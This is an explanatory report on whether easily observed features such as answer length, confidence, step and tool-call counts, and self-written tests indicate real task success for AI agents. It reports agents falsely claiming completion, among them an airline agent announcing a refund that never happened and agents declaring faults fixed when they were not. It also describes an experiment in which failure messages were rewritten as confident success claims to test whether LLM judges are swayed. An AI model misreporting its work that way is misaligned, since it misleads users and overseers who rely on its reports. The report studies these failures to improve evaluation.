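# Length, confidence, step counts and tool calls as stand-ins for task success in AI evaluation

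## What counts as a stand-in for success, and the tests it should pass

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads what they return, then stops and tells the user what it did. That account can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of this. Someone skimming the log of such a case would see a series of tool calls followed by a specific, confident closing message, just as they would in a successful case. People often judge AI work by such features because they are easy to see, and a growing body of research examines how well they indicate whether the AI did the work.

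A stand-in, or proxy feature, is an easily observed feature that people use as evidence of success instead of checking the result. This report covers answer length, formatting, tone, expressed confidence, the number of steps and tool calls an agent took, and the number of tests it wrote for its own code. A verified outcome is success or failure as established by a check that does not rely on the AI's own account, such as tests the agent cannot see, the state of a database after the agent has finished, or the judgement of an expert who does not know which system produced the work. A false success is a claim of completion that the verified outcome contradicts.

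An agent's own check does not count as a verified outcome, even when the agent ran it and reported it accurately. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running software, includes a stress test where an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had tried a write to the database, and the write had succeeded in the short window before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed the outcome checks. Because the stress test ruled out a lasting repair, this result is weak evidence of how often such false reports occur in ordinary work. On the unmodified task, all 17 runs ended in a real repair and a correct report.

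People use stand-ins mostly because checking success directly takes a lot of work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that a program can grade. To assemble it, three expert software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That work produced a check for only those 500 problems. When a company's agent answers a customer or edits an in-house spreadsheet, usually nobody has written a test for that request, and a person has to redo part of the job to find out whether the agent got it right. The log, however, already contains the length of the answer, the number of tool calls and the wording of the last message.

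Fateh and Liu (2026), in *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, a guide for Google Cloud customers, begin with an agent that handled 10,000 tasks in a month and ask how many it got right. Several of the measures they recommend are stand-ins: whether the agent called its tools in the planned order, how long a run took, and how many follow-up questions the user asked. They treat one stand-in as success itself, writing that if someone keeps 80% of a draft, "the agent succeeded". That would also count as a success if the user kept the draft without noticing its errors. Their preferred measure of efficiency, cost per successful task, is sensible, but it requires a count of successes, and for auditing at scale they suggest having a second model read the first one's log. They also propose counting how often people revert an agent's changes, which is closer to a real check.

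Research also favours what is easy to count. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers and found technical measures in 83% of them and human-centred measures, such as trust and usability, in 30%. They see a bias toward metrics that are easy to automate. This is only loose evidence about stand-ins, because their technical category includes task success rate as well as latency and throughput. The numbers also need some caution, because the paper's breakdown gives 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry ones, which cannot average to 83%.

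A run, or trajectory, is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task. A step is one recorded event in a run, and a tool call is a step that runs a command or queries a service, though studies differ in how they count both. A person can read a run from start to finish, but companies and researchers with thousands of runs tend to use an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade another model's output. Advani's judges, for instance, received the record of a run and returned a yes or no on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence between 0 and 1. A reward model also scores outputs, but developers train it on which outputs people preferred, then use its scores to train other models. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, models trained with it will tend to write longer answers, whether or not the extra length helps.

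### Benchmarks that check the result

SWE-bench Verified is one of three benchmarks with independent checks that recur in the research on stand-ins. Its problems come from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before the human fix, and it passes only if its change satisfies every hidden test. Some of these tests failed on the old code and check that the problem is fixed, while others already passed and check that nothing else broke. Such checks have faults too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, are broken.

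*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with a second language model playing the customer. A program determines success mainly from the state of the environment after the conversation, for example whether the database matches the expected one or whether the customer's phone service is connected. Only the agent can change the environment in the airline and retail tasks, but the telecom customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

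AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including ones for shopping, payments and music, which agents operate through 457 programming interfaces. Its 750 tasks take an average of about ten interface calls, as *ProST* (2025) describes, and for each task people wrote conditions that the final database state must meet if the agent did the work correctly. The checks also detect collateral damage, according to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), so an agent that pays the right bill but also deletes a contact should fail.

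### Six tests for a stand-in

The *association test*, the weakest useful test of a feature, checks whether the feature differs between verified successes and verified failures. For example, one might split 1,000 coding runs by whether the hidden tests passed, then see whether the successful runs contain more tool calls.

Studies often report the answer as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains it for medical diagnosis as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For agents, successful and failed runs take the place of sick and healthy patients. Suppose a judge gives three successful runs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two failed runs scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The success has the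 higher score in five of the six possible success-failure pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value clearly below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes. On tau2-bench, the best of Advani's LLM judges reached 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. A judge that gave every success 0.99 and every failure 0.98 would get a perfect 1, even though its scores for the failures are absurd as probabilities. Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies is a separate property, called calibration. AUROC also means little unless the two groups being compared differ in outcome. Advani reports that the same judges did no better than 0.54 on AppWorld, but all 200 runs in that comparison had failed. The agent had claimed success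 in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, and the judges were asked whether it had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5. The 0.54 is therefore poor evidence that judges cannot tell success from failure on AppWorld. The tau2-bench figure is much better evidence of how well judges can tell them apart, because it compares failures with successes.

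A feature can pass the association test just because tasks differ in difficulty. The *same-task comparison* tests whether the difference remains among attempts at the same task. Suppose agents attempt an easy task ten times and a hard task ten times. On the easy task, eight attempts succeed with 12 tool calls each and two fail with 8 each. On the hard task, two succeed with 50 calls each and eight fail with 40 each. The successful attempts used more calls on both tasks, but across all twenty runs the successes average about 20 calls and the failures about 34, which makes long runs look like a bad sign. This is called Simpson's paradox, and the relationship between step count and success can reverse in the same way in real agent logs.

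Even a difference within one task can have several causes. An attempt may run long because the agent is checking its work, or because it went wrong early and is trying to recover. The *intervention test* is to change the feature on purpose and check whether the verified outcome changes. For example, an evaluator could limit tool calls to 20 in a random half of the runs and 60 in the other half, then compare how often each half passes the hidden tests.

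Medicine has a well-known case of a feature that passed the association test and failed this one. Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour response, in place of the outcome patients care about. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, say the usual reason is to make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for this substitution: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. To meet it, the surrogate has to capture every route by which the treatment changes the outcome. If λ is the death rate at time t, S the patient's surrogate history and x the treatment, the condition is λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S),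 meaning that once a doctor knows S, knowing x adds nothing about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict death, and a correlation is evidence only for this second requirement. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a worse prognosis, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium*. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, gave these drugs or a placebo to heart-attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate, presumably by some route other than the extra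 beats.

An intervention test changes how much work the agent does, while the *manipulation test* changes only how the work looks. It checks whether someone can raise the feature without doing more of the task, and whether the grade rises with it. Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had failed and admitted it, and had a language model rewrite the closing message as a confident report of success. For example, a message saying that the refund needed manual approval became one saying that the refund had gone through. The tool calls and verified outcomes stayed the same. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs whose original message had contained an explicit admission of failure. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 39%, but even 14% is a lot when only the wording of the message changed.

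The *transfer test* checks whether a feature still works on new models, tasks and domains. Prentice makes the same point about surrogates, which hold only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Advani trained a simple classifier to tell agents' false successes from real ones by the words in their closing messages. On unseen tasks from the same customer-service domains, it reached an AUROC of 0.85. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it averaged 0.70, because much of what it had learned was the vocabulary of one business. With a hundred labelled examples each of false and real successes from the new domain, it reached 0.83. It scored 0.90 on unseen models, but those models had attempted the same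 tasks as the models in its training data, which probably made that test easier.

The last of the six is the *optimisation test*, which a feature passes if it still tracks success once developers train or select systems to score well on it. For example, longer answers might be correct more often in some collection because careful answers to hard questions take space. If a developer then draws 50 answers to each question and keeps the longest, length passes only if those answers are correct more often than answers picked at random. They may not be, since the longest of the 50 could easily be the one that repeats itself. Training on length applies the same pressure over many rounds, and the model can learn ways of lengthening answers that hardly appeared in the original collection, so the association measured there is no evidence that these longer answers are correct more often.

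The tests a feature has to pass depend on what people use it for. Even after CAST, a doctor can use extra heartbeats to decide which patients to watch closely. A team that wants to choose fifty runs a week for human review needs only a feature that passes the association test on its own agents and tasks. A team that orders its agents to make more tool calls is assuming that the feature passes the intervention test, whether or not it has run one. A company that buys whichever vendor's agent gets the best marks from an LLM judge also needs the manipulation test, since a vendor can rewrite its agent's closing messages more easily than it can fix how the agent handles refunds. Developers who put the feature into a reward model need the optimisation test, which they can run only by training or selecting on the feature and then checking the results.

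## Agent logs: step and tool-call counts compared with checked results

Several benchmarks publish the logs of past agent runs with their checked results, so researchers can test whether step counts are associated with success without running an agent. Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus) on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. It counted each thought, action and result as a separate step. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both benchmarks. The gap was smallest for SWE-agent on Lite (12.6%) and largest for OpenHands on Verified (82.5%), where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs 99.

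The step counts of successful and failed runs overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. OpenHands's successes on Verified took from 18 to 295 steps and its failures from 24 to 297, so a run of 150 steps could belong to either group. Majgaonkar and colleagues still suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation on runs that would fail anyway.

Limits on run length may explain part of the gap. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) notes that OpenHands allows at most 100 rounds of thought, action and result. That makes 300 steps if each part counts separately, and the longest OpenHands runs stopped just short of that number. An agent that has not found a fix may keep trying until it reaches the limit, in which case the run is long because the agent was failing.

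Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones outside coding too. They collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks from four benchmarks and counted each agent message as a step. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from Wikipedia, failed runs averaged 5.2 steps and successful ones 2.7. On GAIA, a set of harder research questions, the averages were 7.8 and 4.0, and on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench they were 15.8 and 12.6.

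The exception was BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where failures averaged 9.6 steps and successes 11.5. Fan and colleagues attribute this to BFCL's stopping rule, which ends a round as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call. A model that stops calling tools too soon therefore fails after only a few steps, whereas on the other three benchmarks a struggling model can keep searching. Whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones can therefore depend on how the benchmark ends its runs.

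### Comparing agents on the same task

None of these comparisons holds the task fixed, so task difficulty may be a confounder that affects both a run's length and its success. Bouzenia and Pradel found that failed runs were longer for two of their three agents, and they interpreted the difference as reflecting task complexity. But they had only 40 runs per agent, about ten of them successful, which is too few to test that interpretation.

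*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyses 9,374 published runs in which 19 agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once each, with few runs missing. Each agent combines a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The agents cover 14 models and eight frameworks. A step here is one action and the response to it.

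They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes. Failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% (GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework) to 111.9% (a 32-billion-parameter model in SWE-agent). This result is not entirely independent of Majgaonkar and colleagues' finding, because the two papers almost certainly analysed some of the same runs. Two of the agents solved exactly as many tasks as their counterparts in Majgaonkar and colleagues' data and show almost the same gaps in length.

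Mehtiyev and Assunção also report Cliff's δ for each agent. This is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. Their values range from 0.173 to 0.567. Converted with the formula (1 + δ)/2, this means that using shorter length to predict success would give an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the agent. That is good enough for choosing which of a single agent's runs to review first.

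The next step was to hold the task fixed. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, which is what one would expect if difficulty drives length. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore turned to the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, leaving out 55 that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved. For each task t they computed

Δ(t) = mean steps of the failed runs − mean steps of the successful runs.

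The sign of the difference reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps over the 416 tasks and failed runs 39.6, so the mean of Δ(t), failed minus successful, was −4.4. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%), a split that would almost never occur by chance, and the same length or shorter on the other 153.

The size of the human fix would not have been an adequate control for difficulty, although researchers often use it as a simpler measure. Of the 55 unsolved tasks, 12 needed no more than ten changed lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each of these 12 would take an hour at most. The best agent on each one found the right file, then usually repaired a symptom of the bug rather than its cause.

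### A worked reversal

An invented example shows that both results can hold in the same logs. It compares a thorough agent, T, with a hasty one, H. Each attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and takes a fixed number of steps on each kind of task, whether or not it succeeds.

| Agent and tasks | Steps per run | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, easy | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| T, hard | 60 | 50 | 50 |
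| H, easy | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| H, hard | 50 | 20 | 80 |

T's 140 successes average (90 × 30 + 50 × 60)/140 = 40.7 steps, and its 60 failures average (10 × 30 + 50 × 60)/60 = 55. H's successes average 26 steps and its failures 44. Someone who reads the logs one agent at a time will conclude that a long run is a sign of failure.

On the easy tasks, though, the two agents' 170 successes average (90 × 30 + 80 × 20)/170 = 25.3 steps, and their 30 failures average 23.3. On the hard tasks, the successes average 57.1 steps and the failures 53.8. Someone who analyzes the same logs separately by difficulty will conclude that longer runs are more likely to succeed.

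Once we know the agent and the kind of task, the step count doesn't help predict success, because each agent takes the same number of steps on that kind of task whether it succeeds or fails. T's failures are longer on average than its successes because T fails mostly on hard tasks, which take it 60 steps. Within each kind of task, successes are longer on average than failures because T solves more tasks than H and takes more steps. Comparing runs on the same task therefore controls for difficulty but not for which agent produced the run.

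Acting on either conclusion could be a mistake. Stopping T at 45 steps would end all 100 of its runs on hard tasks, including the 50 that succeed. Requiring H to take ten more steps might gain nothing. The table would be the same whether T does better because of its extra steps or because it has a better model and happens to be wordy.

### Equally good agents with very different step counts

The same-task result probably changes when the agents change, as it should if it depends on which agents take more steps. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ran 27 models on 191 tasks with the same framework and tools. In their averages for the 43 tasks that require working out a strategy, the more accurate models tend to make fewer tool calls, with a rank correlation of about −0.4.

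Failed runs account for some of that, since the averages include them, but large differences remain on tasks that both models in a pair solved. On 105 such tasks, Gemini-4-Argon averaged 16.4 calls, while the less accurate Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 36.0. In a pool of agents like this one, failed runs would probably be longer than successful ones even on the same task, the opposite of what Mehtiyev and Assunção found. If so, the sign of the same-task comparison probably wouldn't pass the transfer test.

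Agents with equal success can also differ widely in effort. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, but they averaged 26.2 and 62.4 calls respectively. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 coding runs and found 60 pairs of agents that used the same framework and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how they worked, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code, and the number of test runs. As a control, they split repeated runs of a single agent into two halves, and the halves differed that much only 6.4% of the time.

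Action counts also vary with settings and model releases. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions per task at its low reasoning setting and 54.4 at its extra-high one. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 on the same 110 tasks. A team that flags runs above a fixed count, such as 40 actions, would have to set a new threshold every time it changed the model or a setting.

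### Holding both the task and the agent fixed

A stricter comparison adjusts for the task and the agent together, as *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) did for video editing. Sixteen agents attempted 56 editing jobs once each, for a total of 896 runs. A run succeeded if the finished video passed tests of its format, content and the client's explicit requirements, and then a quality test in which three AI judges scored it against a professional edit. Only 125 runs (14%) succeeded. Video editors also watched each delivered video next to the professional version, without knowing which was which. The second outcome was how often they preferred the agent's version or had no preference.

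When whole agents were compared, some easily measured signals appeared to track success. Among the 12 agents with recorded costs, the more expensive ones tended to succeed more often (rank correlation 0.79). Agents that checked their own output more also tended to succeed more often (0.73), but running time was barely correlated with success (0.15).

The correlation for cost, however, falls to about 0.5 when all 16 agents are included. The higher figure leaves out four agents whose costs Gupta and colleagues had to estimate from token counts, including one that edited with a mouse and keyboard, cost about $42 per run and succeeded on two jobs. A correlation across agents also does not show a buyer what spending more on one model would achieve. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on ten jobs in each of two frameworks, but cost about $17 per run in one and $41 in the other.

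To find out whether such signals separate good runs from bad ones, Gupta and colleagues measured 17 features of how the agents worked, in 810 runs where a coding agent delivered a video. For each feature they fitted a model of this form:

outcome = agent baseline + task baseline + β × feature + error.

The two baselines, known as fixed effects, account for how good each agent is overall and how hard each task is. β then measures whether an agent did better than expected on the tasks where it showed more of the feature than expected. In the invented example with T and H, the agent and the task completely determine the step count, so no variation in step count would remain for β to measure.

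Seventeen features and two outcomes make 34 tests, and one or two of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/34, the next below 0.05/33, and so on. With both baselines in the model, no feature passed for either outcome.

With only the task baseline, which in effect compares agents on the same task, one feature passed. Agents that checked a rendered video and then rendered it again did better with the human editors, by 2.1 percentage points per standard deviation of the feature. Adding the agent baseline shrank the estimate to 1.5 points, and it no longer passed. The habit may help someone choose between agents, but there is little evidence that it helps in choosing between two runs of the same agent. Closing messages would have helped even less, since 93% of them claimed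 full success.

The analysis behind this null result could easily have missed a modest effect, because there were few successes and the quality test is noisy for individual videos. The test ranked whole agents well, but on single edits it agreed with the majority of human editors only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's κ of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Sometimes the number of tool calls is not even associated with success. In *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), Zhang, Han and colleagues gave 16 models two tools for answering questions about surgical images, one that searches a medical library and one that outlines objects in the image. Successful attempts averaged 2.32 tool calls and failed ones 2.36. Limits on both tools kept the counts low, so there was little room for a difference.

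Which tool the models used mattered more. They searched the library in 71.8% of successful attempts and 65.0% of failed ones, and used the outlining tool in 56.4% of successful attempts and 69.8% of failed ones. Task mix was again a confounder. Attempts that used both tools failed more often in the raw data, but that association largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the task.

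### What the steps contain

A step count gives every step equal weight, even though some steps contribute more than others. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two agents with the same framework on a SWE-bench Verified task that needs a one-line fix to how Django, a web framework, formats decimal numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and solved the task. GPT-4 took 36 steps but edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

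Successful runs can also include many steps that don't advance the task. In *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Claude Opus 5 occasionally completed every subgoal of a task but took more than 50 steps that served none of them. Liu and colleagues checked each tool call against a map of the evidence that a task requires. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved one of the tasks, and each made two calls that found new evidence, but GPT-6.1 Sol made three calls in total and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made fifteen. Such a map can miss useful exploration, so it may undercount DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's useful calls.

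The order of an agent's work looks more promising as a sign of success than the amount. Across their 19 agents, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests or reproducing the bug, also solved more tasks (0.50). At one extreme, Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks.

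But these are correlations across 19 agents, so they have the same problem as the cost figure for video editing. Newer and stronger models may read before they edit and also solve more tasks for other reasons. The model matters a great deal in this data. Within the SWE-agent framework, changing the model moved the solve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points, while switching Claude 4 Sonnet to another framework changed it by only 3.8. The validation correlation also has an exception, the Trae framework with a Doubao model, which spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and solved 78.5% of the tasks, almost as many as the best agent.

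Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could watch the first ten steps and flag runs in which the agent starts editing too soon. But when they plotted these habits for six agents, each agent behaved much the same way on small fixes as on large ones. If Claude 3 Opus edits at step 0 on every task, the monitor will flag all of its runs, including the ones that succeed. The flags would then identify a weak agent, which was already clear from its solve rate. To be useful on single runs, the signal would have to separate an agent's successes from its own failures, and the reported correlations do not test that.

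### What logs cannot show about cause

In all of these logs, the agent chose how many steps to take, partly in response to how the work was going, so a run may be long because the agent ran into trouble. Adjusting for the task and the agent does not remove this problem, because trouble varies between attempts. The problem could also hide a real benefit of checking. If agents check most when they are struggling, checking could help every time and still be no more common in successful runs. The same applies to the share of validation, so experiments are needed to test whether a larger share raises success, such as those that change how many tests agents write for their own code.

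Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task comes closest to solving this problem with logs alone. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models had attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why its results varied between those runs.

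Lee compared the tools used in each run with the usual tools for its task, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. The comparison used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If the usual tools are A, B, C and D, and a run uses A, B, C and E, the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, and 0.053 higher after adjusting for run length. Tool choice therefore gives some information about the outcome that run length does not, but not much, since successful runs were closer to the usual set in only about 60% of the combinations of model and task.

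Lee calls this a causal mechanism because only random sampling separates one attempt from another. But this randomness does not isolate the effect of tool choice, because it also determines whether the model misreads a file or forgets an instruction. A model that has made such a mistake may then use unusual tools to recover. The timing fits this explanation at least as well as Lee's. Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to about the same extent through the first half, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end, when a model recovering from a mistake would be trying other tools.

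Lee accepts that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the unusual tool choices and the failure. The paper estimates that restarting the runs with the least usual tool choices would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but this rests on an assumption because nobody restarted any runs. Lee describes an experiment that would settle whether unusual tool choices cause failure, in which researchers would copy a run three quarters of the way through, let one copy continue, steer the other back towards the usual tools, and compare how often each succeeds.

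## Experiments that make models do more or less work

To find out whether extra work helps, researchers have varied how many tests coding agents write for their own code, how much reasoning models write out before they answer, and how many tool calls an agent may make.

### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. These included 3,000 published runs in which six models each attempted all 500 tasks. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework that gives a model only a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves the model to decide whether and how to test.

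The six models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 created a test file on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Ranking the models by this rate would put MiniMax M2 first, at 98.6%, but it solved only 61.0% of the tasks, the second-lowest score.

Claude Opus 4.5 created test files slightly more often in its successful runs (84.9%) than in its failed ones (79.7%). But when it did write tests, it averaged fewer files in successful runs (3.3) than in failed ones (4.2). It also ran the tests more often in the failed runs. It may test more when it is struggling.

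For these figures, Chen and colleagues counted only Python files whose names mark them as tests. A model that ran the project's existing tests or a quick check at the command line was counted as writing no tests, so GPT-5.2 may have checked far more than 2.4% of its fixes.

The researchers changed the prompt for four of the models and reran each on the same 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the line about edge cases and told the models not to write any new test files or scripts.

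| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the model switched as told | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 466 | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 184 | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 340 | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 373 | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 |

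The totals changed by 0, −5, −13 and −9 tasks, and none of these changes is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based only on the tasks whose outcome changed and compares the split between gains and losses with what coin flips would produce. Kimi gained 43 tasks and lost 56. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

These results don't rule out a modest effect from writing tests. If the ban on test files really made Kimi solve ten fewer tasks, an experiment of this size would probably not have detected it. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, or from 32 fewer solved tasks to 6 more. Because 99 outcomes changed, losses would have had to exceed gains by about 21 to reach significance, even without a correction for making four comparisons.

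Both models that had to stop writing tests solved fewer tasks. Together they lost 113 tasks and gained 91. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The ban may well have lowered their success rates by a couple of percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the interval for the effect of the extra test files runs from 2.8 points worse to 2.8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

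On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 and gained 28. That difference would be significant by itself, but the way these tasks were selected may explain some of it. DeepSeek's original runs succeeded 63% of the time when it wrote a test file and 40% when it didn't, so selecting tasks where it wrote one may favour those on which the first run happened to go well. A second run would then tend to do worse on them even with the same prompt. On the 54 tasks where DeepSeek wrote no test file in either run, it gained 11 and lost only 3, which the disappearance of test files can't explain.

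Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2's unchanged total hides changes in which tasks it solved, since 27 failures became successes and 27 successes became failures. The new tests may have caused some of these changes, by catching errors on some tasks and misleading the model on others. But a model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next with identical instructions, as Lee's Toolathlon data showed. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so nobody knows how many of the 54 outcomes would have changed even with the same prompt. For the other three models, the second set of runs also used a newer version of the framework, so the prompt was not the only difference.

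The effect on resource use is much clearer. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it used 9.0% more input tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) and 19.8% more output tokens but solved no more tasks. When the models could not write tests, Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens and made 35.4% fewer calls to the model, and DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer input tokens. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task, because the best single estimate of the ban's effect on Kimi is a loss of 13 solved tasks.

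The contents of the test files suggest why writing more of them has so little effect. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, which stop with an error if a condition is false. A print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so the model has to notice the mistake itself. More than half of each model's assertions compared a result with an exact expected value. The model usually has to work out that value, so if it misunderstood the bug report, its test may well repeat the misunderstanding.

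### Giving agents better tests

Tests can help a lot when they contain information the agent lacks. Most software projects keep regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes with an average of 11,769 such tests, too many for an agent to run after every edit. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces TestPrune, a tool that picks about nine of these tests for each task.

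TestPrune has a language model read the bug report, list the functions that might be at fault, and choose ten test files that seem relevant. It runs the tests in those files and records which lines of the suspect functions each one executes. It then builds its selection greedily, in each round adding the tests that cover the most lines not yet covered by a chosen test. Running the full set took almost 24 minutes on average, and running the selection took 52 seconds.

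Two coding agents solved more tasks with these tests. SWE-agent went from 170 to 186 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and Trae Agent went from 325 to 351 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Both gains are statistically significant. The runs also became shorter, from 64.6 to 58.3 steps for SWE-agent and from 39.7 to 37.7 for Trae Agent. Anyone who took longer runs as a sign of thorough work would therefore have missed the improvement.

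TestPrune's tests shortened the agent's work on one Django bug. The agent's first fix repaired a complicated kind of database query but broke a simpler kind. With the tests, the agent found the damage at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it found the damage only at step 64, spent more than another 50 steps fixing and reverting, and failed.

The same tests also caused some failures. SWE-agent failed 8 tasks that it had solved before, and Trae Agent failed 17. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues found that the main reason was tests that covered the code in general but not the reported bug. When these tests all passed, the agent treated its fix as correct and stopped looking. It relied too much on passing tests, which are also a stand-in for success.

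Part of the gain may also come from the instructions rather than the tests. The agents with TestPrune were told to run its tests at the start and again after writing a fix, while the original agents chose which tests to run and when.

Better tests do not always help, however. A bug-reproduction test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. Mini-SWE-agent normally writes its own. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that step with each of three specialised test generators in turn, using GPT-5.4 on 100 issues. The unmodified agent solved 74 issues, and the versions with specialised tests solved 71, 71 and 73. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

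Bad tests do not fully explain this. One of the generators, AssertFlip, produced a test that failed before the true fix and passed after it on 70 of the 100 issues. On those 70, the agent solved only two more issues than the plain agent.

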